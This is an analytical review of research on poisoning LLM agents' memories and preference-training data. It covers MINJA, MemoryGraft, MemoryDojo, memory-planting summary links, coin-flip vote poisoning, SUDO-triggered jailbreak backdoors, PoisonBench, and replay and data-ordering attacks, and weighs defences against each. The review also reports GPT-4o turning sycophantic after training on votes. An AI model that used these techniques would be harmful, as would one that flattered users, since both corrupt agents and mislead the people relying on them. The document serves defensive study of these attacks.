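Some agents save each request with the reasoning that followed, and use the most similar records as worked examples for later requests. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user poisons these records without direct access to the agent's memory.

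In one test, the attacker wanted a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asked about patient A. The attacker asked normal questions about A but added a false explanation of why the agent should use B's data. The agent repeated the explanation in its reasoning, and the software saved the result as a record. The attacker then kept asking, including less of the explanation each time. The agent still produced the false reasoning because it was copying its own earlier records. The final record paired an ordinary-looking question with the false reasoning, so a search was likely to return it when a real user asked something similar.

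Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, and the attack later worked on 76.8% of the victims' queries. The success rate ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for swapped products with GPT-4o.

These results depend on all users sharing one memory. The medical agent's memory started with four records, and the other agents' memories started empty. The researchers mixed in 30 to 50 legitimate queries, but none mentioned the patient, drug, product or term under attack. The memory therefore held no correct record on the same subject that the agent could use instead of the poisoned ones.

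When the number of legitimate queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapped patients, but only from 96% to 89% for swapped drugs and from 99% to 98% for swapped products. Dong and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger for patients because the questions in that dataset are short and similar to one another, which makes it harder for the search to pick out the poisoned records.

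In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap with six legitimate records already in the store, including two about the patient under attack. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Legitimate records at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
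| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate records almost stopped the attack when the agent retrieved only three records. When it retrieved more, the poisoned records were included again. In the last row, six legitimate records and four attack queries add up to ten, so the agent may have been reading its entire memory, yet the attack still failed most of the time.

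This test used only one pair of patients. It also ranked records by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. This measure favours short questions containing the right patient number over questions with an added explanation. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records. But the total may matter less than the number of correct records close to the victim's question, and a new patient has no such records.

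The direct remedy for MINJA is to give each user a separate memory store. An attacker could still take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but that is much harder than typing questions into one's own. With separate stores, however, the agent can no longer learn from other users' work, which is the reason for sharing the memory.

Screening is less reliable. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for this kind of patient swap, it flagged 131 of 135 attack queries against the medical agent but none of the 135 against the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135 medical attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate queries.

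Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues instead gave each record a trust score before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate records, leaving a safe but empty memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with the highest possible score, 54 of which were poisoned.

### False records of success

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, placed the poison in a document instead of a conversation. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that runs on GPT-4o and can execute code it finds in documentation. The code in the attacker's document built a memory store containing 100 sensible records and 10 that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that had worked before.

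The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The software ran one search for matching words and another for similar meaning, then combined the results, so a poisoned record needed to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

This figure measures retrieval, not how often the agent took the unsafe shortcuts. The attacker's document also supplied the legitimate records, so the attacker chose which records the poisoned ones competed with. A store built up from the user's own work might return fewer poisoned records.

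The remedy is to restrict what can write to the agent's memory. Code from a document should not be able to create memories, and only the software that ran a task should be able to record it as a success. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign its own records. They didn't test this, and it would not stop MINJA, an attack in which the agent writes the poisoned records itself.

### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

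In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in which the attacker could insert text only once. They added an instruction to the output of one tool, such as an email the agent had opened, usually during the first task. The agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, then continued with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Its memory software saved information after each task and retrieved some of it before the next.

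Yang and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems. With an empty memory store and tasks from a single field, a plain instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeatedly revise the instruction using the results of trial runs. The revised versions affected 9% to 46%.

They also tested stores that already held about 50 harmless conversations, with later tasks drawn from all four fields. The table shows how far the poison spread.

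| Memory system | Runs in which it was saved | Later tasks for which it was retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |

The share of tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved. For A-MEM, the search returned the poison in 38% of tasks and the agent acted on it in 12.3% of those, so about 4.7% of all tasks were affected.

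The systems blocked the poison at different steps. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step often dropped the instruction. Graphiti saved the poison every time but rarely retrieved it. Its search returns short statements about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, these statements left out the instruction, even though it was stored word for word.

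The low percentages in the fourth column can be misleading. With Memora, the poison affected only about one task in twenty, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task. A single affected task may be enough for the attack to succeed if the injected instruction is to forward an invoice to the attacker.

The harmless conversations account for only part of the difference between the empty and filled stores, because the mix of tasks also changed. When Letta was tested on mixed tasks, the poison affected about 15% of later tasks without the earlier conversations and none with them. All five systems retrieved the poison less often and were less affected by it when the store already held conversations. Fifty conversations is a short history for an assistant in daily use, and because these were general chats, they may have competed with the poison less than records of similar tasks would.

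Source labels are the direct remedy for this attack. If each memory is labelled as coming from the user, a tool or another agent, the software can refuse to save an email's contents as a user preference. The software has to enforce that rule, since a model that only reads the label may ignore it. Yang and colleagues did not test defences, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that memories from tools and other agents corrupted more responses than memories from user input, which gives some support for treating sources differently. Without a defence, poisoned memories corrupted 55–67% of responses across ten agents. Memory sanitisation, which tries to remove harmful entries, reduced the overall rate to 27%, but the rate was 37% at the hardest of three levels.

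Restricting what an agent saves also makes its memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that save and retrieve aggressively perform better on long tasks but give attackers more openings. Existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly covered attacks on memory.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

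Companies have already tried to plant memories in real users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. Many were built into website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source.

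All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves. The attack requires little skill because free tools make such links easy to produce, and the assistant is designed to save what its user asks it to remember. The request in the link appears to come from the user.

Microsoft reports how often companies tried this, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

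A separate store for each user does not help here, because the victim's click sends the prompt from the victim's own account. The assistant could address this more directly by asking the user before saving anything from a prompt that arrived through a link. Microsoft recommends checking where such links lead and reviewing saved memories. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view and delete individual memories or turn memory off. Users may still overlook a poisoned entry, since a note that they trust a particular company looks like an ordinary preference. Showing each entry's source link and date would make a poisoned one easier to recognise.

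### Expiry, deletion and later training

Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned memory lasts, but Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can still insert the memory shortly before the victim's request. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues lowered the trust scores of older records, but in a simulation this removed none of the 54 poisoned records.

Some poisoned memories lose their effect over time even without an expiry date. In the mixed-task runs without earlier conversations, the poison affected fewer tasks as time passed in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, where it still affected about 15% of tasks after more than 30 tasks. Letta supplies a core memory to the model every time, so a poisoned entry there reaches the model without being retrieved by a search. Expiry could be most useful for this kind of memory, although it would also delete preferences that the user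 wants to keep.

Removing duplicates helps against attacks that rely on repetition. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that required an agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Deduplication would also stop someone from replaying one genuine record until its copies crowded out the others. It would not catch MINJA, whose records differ slightly from one another.

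Deleting the original entry may not be enough. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, its software can save that action as a new record that preserves the instruction. With the revised instructions and initially empty stores, 37% to 63% of poisoned retrievals in the five systems included such later copies. To remove every copy, the operator needs to know which memories the agent had read when it wrote each new one.

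Deleting records from the store also comes too late if the operator has already trained on them. A task record contains a request and a response, like an SFT example, so a developer could train the next version on records marked as successful.

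## Can ordinary users change a model through their prompts and votes?

In experiments, ordinary users can change a model through their prompts and votes, but the effect is much stronger when the model picks between two given answers than when it writes its own. Users of Cursor's Composer, like users of a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, supply the prompt and the reaction but not the response. A user who wants the next version to state a falsehood must therefore get the current version to state it first, and then vote for it.

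In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested this attack on small open models, trying to plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure code.

### Getting the model to write the false answer

One of the invented facts is about an animal called a wag. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples if it lands heads, or that the wag is not a recognised species if it lands tails. The attacker upvotes the first reply and downvotes the second. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt ends with the question "What is a Wag?"

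The main experiments trained the model on these votes with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning. KTO needs only one response and a verdict of good or bad, rather than a pair of responses, which helps an attacker because each vote completes a training example. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *KTO* that such verdicts are cheaper and more abundant than comparisons. Their method matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a leading pairwise method, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

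The version that Hillel and colleagues used minimises

L(θ) = E[1 − σ(f · β · (r(x, y) − z₀(x)))],

where

r(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The model is π_ref before this round of training and π_θ during it, so r measures how much more likely the response has become. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses the model now gives to that prompt. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1 in these experiments, controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. The full method also weights good and bad examples separately, which helps when one kind greatly outnumbers the other, as *SLIME* (2026) explains.

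Training makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted responses less likely. At the start, r and z₀ are both 0 and the loss on every example is 0.5. If a response becomes ten times as likely while z₀ stays near 0, its loss falls to 0.44 if it was upvoted and rises to 0.56 if it was downvoted. The formula has no term for whether a response is true or whether the prompt told the model to write it.

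The coin flip matters because votes have little effect on a response that the model almost never or almost always gives. If the false answer never appears, the attacker can't vote for it. If it always appears, an upvote has nothing left to increase. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote then shifts the odds in proportion to 1 − p, but the attacker can cast it only on a fraction p of attempts. The average effect per attempt is proportional to

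p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Downvotes on the true answer follow the same rule. Hillel and colleagues also describe their attack as choosing prompts for which r starts near zero. But r starts at zero for every response, because the model in training and the reference model are identical at first, so the uncertainty of the answer is the better explanation.

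The models' coin flips were not perfectly fair, but they were close enough. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text around it. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

A reward for the false answer in the coin game can affect other conversations because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes the sentence about wags more likely after one prompt also changes how the model processes other prompts about wags. The effect should carry over better when prompts are more alike, which is why the stronger version of the attack includes the question a later user might ask.

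### Strong results in two-choice tests, weak ones in open answers

A standard training run used 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated responses. Training took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor. A script simulated the voting by pairing the attack prompts with prepared responses and labels, instead of collecting them from someone using a live chatbot.

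The researchers tested each trained model in two ways, without the coin-flip instruction. In one test, the model chose between a false statement and a true one, or between insecure and secure code. In the other, it answered an open question, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer contained the planted claim. For code, the researchers used a simple check for the insecure setting. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human reviewers on all the answers they checked, although the team had revised GPT-4o's instructions after inspecting earlier mistakes.

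| Attack, with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 | False or insecure option chosen in two-choice test | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, coin flip only | 51%, up from 5% | Model returned to its original answers |
| Invented animals, coin flip and question | 65%, up from 5% | Model returned to its original answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model returned to its original answers |
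| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |
| Attacker writes the training examples directly | 97% | 93% |

The two-choice results show a real change, but a model choosing at random would score 50%. The plain coin-flip prompt moved the model from mostly rejecting the invented animals to choosing about evenly. Only the version that included the question made it choose the false statement more than half the time.

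The baseline was higher for false financial news. Even before training, the model chose false claims 34% of the time, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous. In another run, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a success rate of 73%, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

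After training on the invented animals, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at around 60%, so an operator who relied on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

Invented facts and false news had almost no effect on open-ended answers in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even with up to 40% of the examples poisoned. The model still reverted to what it had said before training. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the model's answers contained the planted material. Hillel and colleagues take this as a sign that enough poisoned votes could eventually overcome the model's earlier knowledge. They may be right, but an attacker who needs 5,000 votes and control of half the training set has little in common with an ordinary user.

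The DPO results were also small. Hillel and colleagues call them "comparable to KTO", but 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced in the two-choice test. Their wording also leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. DPO works on pairs, minimising

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β · (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the two, which it can do by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one much more common. This might account for part of the difference, but the experiments do not test it.

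In the last row of the table, the researchers wrote training examples directly, pairing a plain question with the false answer, and the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended responses. This shows that preference tuning can teach a model false facts. An ordinary user has more trouble doing so because the model seems to associate the false answer with the coin game rather than with the plain question.

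The two-choice test may hide this problem because, like the game, it puts a true sentence and a false one in the prompt and has the model pick between them. A model could learn to prefer sentences in which wags exist when shown them, yet never produce one when asked what a wag is.

The exception was the attack that planted insecure code, using the setting `verify=False`. This setting tells a Python program not to check the identity of the server it contacts, which lets someone on the network intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack succeeded because the model had already learned the setting and only had to use it more often, whereas the false facts contradicted what it had learned. The training prompts were also closer to normal use. They asked for working code, with or without the setting depending on the coin flip, and the model responded with a complete program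 instead of a sentence copied from the prompt.

Published examples of the training and test prompts both name the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The 60% result therefore shows that the habit persists without the coin flip, but it is weaker evidence about whether the habit would spread to code for other websites.

### What this means for commercial systems

The results show that barring users from writing training responses is not enough protection, because a prompt can dictate the response. But the training experiments did not include any commercial system, and companies may use safeguards that outsiders cannot examine, so the results do not show that one person can make a major chatbot repeat a lie to everyone else.

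The attack requires an operator that trains on votes, as OpenAI has done. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a company statement that lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals used to teach its models. The attacker's conversations must also get through any selection before training. A request to flip a coin and recite one of two sentences looks odd, and a filter could easily remove hundreds of such requests. An attacker could disguise the request. Hillel and colleagues varied the wording, using random bits and games as well as coins, but did not test whether these variations would get past a filter. Limits on how much each account can contribute would also make the attack harder.

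Votes from other users could help or hurt the attacker. In the experiments, ordinary examples came from a general collection, so few were likely to concern wags or a sudden fall in share prices. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this unrelated feedback does little to cancel the poisoned votes. On a popular subject, other users would presumably ask similar questions and upvote correct answers. A little-known company or product would have less protection, much as a new patient did in the memory attacks described earlier.

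The risk may be greater for coding assistants than for general chatbots. Insecure code was the only planted behaviour that often appeared in open-ended answers, and producing it does not require the model to learn any new information. A user of an assistant like Cursor's could ask for insecure code and keep the resulting edit, which might count as approval. But Cursor trains its models using reinforcement learning with a reward of its own design, not KTO on individual votes, so the 60% figure cannot be applied to Cursor.

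Many operators also put a reward model between the votes and the chatbot, so poisoned feedback has to survive the training of both.

### Attackers with more control over preference data

Earlier research measured what happens at those two stages when the attacker has a more privileged position. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator, someone an AI company pays to write prompts and pick the better of two responses. The annotator writes harmful requests ending in a secret word, such as "SUDO", and always picks the more harmful response. The aim is a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing that word.

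Like a chatbot user, this annotator cannot write the responses. But the attack is easier for the annotator, because the model has not yet had safety training and produces harmful text more readily. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding the secret word to prompts in a public dataset from Anthropic and reversing the labels.

Poisoning only 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. The model remained accurate on prompts without the word even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so ordinary tests would not reveal the attack. The choice of secret word made little difference, and poisoning the most harmful conversations worked no better than poisoning random ones.

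The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reliably survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or more than 2,000 in this dataset. Rando and Tramèr attribute this partly to the attacker's lack of control over what the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. The reward model may score harmful text highly, but the chatbot has to produce some before it can receive that score. The coin flip solves this problem for a user who votes on responses directly.

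The 5% figure also assumes that the operator reuses the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning, so the secret word appears there too. Longer training or a narrower target, such as requests about murder, reduced the amount of poisoned data needed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount may still be impractical for a real attacker.

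An attacker who can write the responses can influence the model more directly. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added preference pairs in which the better response expressed a chosen opinion about a person, company or other subject. The reward model then strongly favoured such responses over ordinary good ones. The researchers trained the chatbot in rounds on the responses that the reward model ranked highest. The more strongly the reward model favoured the planted responses, the more often the chatbot produced them, and this relationship strengthened with each round. When the reward model's preference was below a certain strength, every attack failed. Negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

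*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 models under a similar attack, using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The attacker had GPT-4o-mini rewrite preferred responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and the poisoned pairs made up 3% of the training data. The trigger was the innocuous question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

The table shows how much more often the trained models mentioned each subject when the trigger was present, compared with models trained on clean data.

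| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. Qwen-1.5-14B was among the largest tested and one of the most vulnerable, while the smaller Yi-1.5-9B was almost unaffected. Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama-2-7B, for example, rarely mentioned Tesla but almost always mentioned Trump. An experiment with one model and a few planted claims, such as the one with Zephyr and the wags, is therefore weak evidence about other models and claims.

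DPO was clearly vulnerable in these tests. The attack in the coin-flip experiment probably worked poorly on DPO because of the attacker's limited control, the small number of examples or the particular model, not because DPO generally resists poisoning.

### Attempts on real systems

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known case of users corrupting a deployed model, but it is uncertain how much the model learned from them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, intending it to learn from conversations. Users sent it racist and other offensive messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

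Users got Tay to post many of its worst tweets by telling it to repeat after them. Repeating a message requires no training, and it is unclear whether this ability was built in or picked up by Tay. Other offensive replies, including one that denied the Holocaust, were not produced this way. They might have come from recent conversations that the software stored, from changed weights or from the original training data. Tay shows that users can make a public chatbot produce terrible output within hours, but it is not clear evidence that they retrained it.

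Spammers have tried to influence retraining more directly. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and Google can use these reports as labels for training its filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spam groups tried to shift the filter's learned boundary by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

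These spammers had more control than a chatbot user does, because they wrote the messages as well as casting the votes. They also had more control over labels than the attacker in the early spam-filter experiment described above, who left the labelling to the filter's users. In that experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to just 1% of its training messages.

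Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts on Gmail changed the filter. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so even a successful attack on one part might not have let much spam through. The account is good evidence that attackers will organise false feedback on a large scale when they can profit from it, but not that the feedback works.

The clearest public evidence that votes can change a commercial chatbot comes from a case with no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

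OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Its early assessment was that the new reward based on user votes, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so even honest votes could make the model more sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed to the problem.

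OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that had learned to win votes could be expected to do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

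Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The GPT-4o episode supports his concern about votes in aggregate. It is weak evidence about what a single malicious user could do, since the shift presumably reflected a preference that a great many people shared. A targeted attack would need far fewer matching votes and would be harder to spot. Users noticed within days that ChatGPT had started flattering them, whereas a false claim about one obscure company might reach only the few people who asked about it.

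## What happens when a valid request is replayed into the training data?

When a training pipeline accepts k copies of one record, that record gets k times the weight of a record that appears once. Because each copy is genuine, a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. A brief search found no published experiment on replaying genuine requests into a language model's retraining data. That such an attack would work is therefore inferred from this weighting and from experiments on other kinds of repetition.

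### How copies add weight

Training usually minimises the average loss over N records,

L(θ) = [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)] / N,

where ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ fits record i. If record 1 appears k times, the average becomes

L(θ) = [k·ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)] / (N + k − 1).

The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights, has the same form. Record 1 therefore contributes k times as much to the gradient, relative to the other records, as a single copy would, just as if the operator had deliberately given it a sample weight of k.

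Suppose 1,000 users vote on an answer and 400 of them upvote it. A model that predicts the probability q of an upvote has the total loss

−400 log q − 600 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.4. An attacker now captures one upvote and gets the pipeline to accept 200 more copies of it. The log contains 600 upvotes in 1,200 votes, so the best prediction rises to 50%. Every copied vote is genuine, but one person's opinion counts 201 times.

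| Extra copies accepted | Upvotes | All votes | Share of upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 50% |
| 500 | 900 | 1,500 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 5,400 | 6,000 | 90% |

Each further rise takes more copies, but a small rise may be enough to change the model's behaviour if that behaviour depends on a threshold. Under the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab, a suggestion is worth showing only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. If they accept 200 of 1,000 similar suggestions, the average reward is negative. Adding 67 copies of one acceptance would make it slightly positive, if the pipeline counted them.

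A record with k times the weight does not change the model's behaviour k times as much. Once the model gives the recorded response with high probability, further copies change it little. Many training algorithms also rescale their updates, so a gradient k times as large doesn't produce a step k times as large.

### Experiments with repeated records

The closest evidence comes from privacy research. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested how often a private detail must appear in fine-tuning data before a model will reproduce it. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 extra records, each included between 1 and 50 times. Each extra record contained a passage of text and the email address or phone number that followed it. They then gave each model the passages alone and checked whether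 its output contained the email address or phone number that followed.

LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the details that had appeared 5 times, 64.4% of those that had appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at 10 copies and 61.7% at 50. Different records appeared at each frequency, so a further test on Gemma-2-2B used the same 50 records throughout. The rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50, which is strong evidence that the extra copies caused the increase.

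Ten copies made up about 0.01% of the examples in the main experiment, few enough that an attacker could hide them in a large log. But the model trained on each copy three times, because training made three passes over the data.

The training data looked much as it would after a replay attack, with exact copies of a prompt and its response among ordinary examples, though this was not such an attack. Replaying a logged conversation could probably make a small model repeat the logged response to the same prompt. It is less clear whether the replay would change answers to other prompts, because the tests reused the training passages word for word. There was also no other record that supplied a competing answer, whereas the vote example includes 600 downvotes that work against the replay.

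Noor and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, which limits how strongly any one example can change the weights in a training step. This delayed the effect in some models. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced almost nothing at 10 copies, but its reproduction rate still reached 100% at 50. With Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. Clipping is a weak defence against replay partly because it applies to each copy separately, so each of 50 copies can still change the weights up to the limit.

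Adding random noise after clipping, a method known as DP-SGD, worked much better. All 9,600 attempts to recover a detail in the main test failed. But on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47%, and VaultGemma-1B's fell from 64% to 32%, about the level of guessing. DP-SGD's mathematical guarantee also weakens as the number of copies grows, so the result at 50 copies covers only the attacks tested, and stronger ones might succeed.

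More copies may be needed in pre-training. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) examined real email addresses from Enron emails, which are part of a public training dataset. Across 63 runs, the researchers recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses that had appeared once and 1,191 of 4,422 that had appeared at least 50 times. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 appearances, then climbed steeply. Because nobody controlled which addresses were repeated, other differences may explain part of the gap. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), says it is unclear how the timing of duplicates during training affects memorisation. This matters for replay because copies sent in one burst could all enter the same training round.

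Repetition can also make a model worse overall. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from repeating a much smaller sample. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one with 340 to 400 million. Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little damage. They suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the sample but needs much of its capacity to do so.

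Repetition damaged some abilities more than others. When 3% of tokens were repeats, models did only as well on a text-copying test as models a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of models only slightly smaller.

An attacker would struggle to cause this kind of damage through replay alone, since the copies in the 800-million-parameter example totaled 10 billion tokens. A faulty pipeline that repeatedly reads a whole archive is a more plausible cause. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm from repeating data grows faster than the number of repeats, especially for larger models and smaller sets of unique data.

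Repetition isn't always harmful, however. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data, while OLMo-3's developers capped repetition at 4 to 7 passes. But in a replay attack, the attacker rather than the developer chooses what to repeat.

### Changing only the order of genuine data

An attacker can also damage a model with genuine data without making any record count more. Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model's weights after each small batch of examples and assumes that the software chooses batches at random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can do this damage by controlling the order of the data.

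Order matters because each update changes the starting point for the next one. If training uses batch A and then batch B, the new weights are approximately

θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the original weights, η is the size of the training step, and H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights change. Training on B first replaces the last term with η²H_A g_B. One swap has a small effect, but an attacker who controls thousands of batches can make these effects add up.

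In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, models trained normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to 78–80%. Moving individual images between batches reduced accuracy to close to that of random guessing once the attack began. But rearranging whole batches made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles.

Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors without putting a trigger in the training data. They calculated the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then searched for unaltered images whose combined gradient was similar. With full access to the model, their most effective trigger worked 91% of the time, compared with over 99% when they trained on altered images. Without that access, it worked at most 68% of the time. Another trigger, made of nine white lines, worked at most 34% of the time with access and 18%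 without.

These attacks are only analogous to replay. In one variant, examples could repeat or go missing, but in others the attacker used every example exactly once. The attacker also had to control part of the training system, such as the storage software or the code that selects batches. A user who resends a request has no such control. If the operator shuffles the collected data, that user loses most of their influence over its order, but the copies still carry extra weight in training.

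### Fake visits to real recommenders

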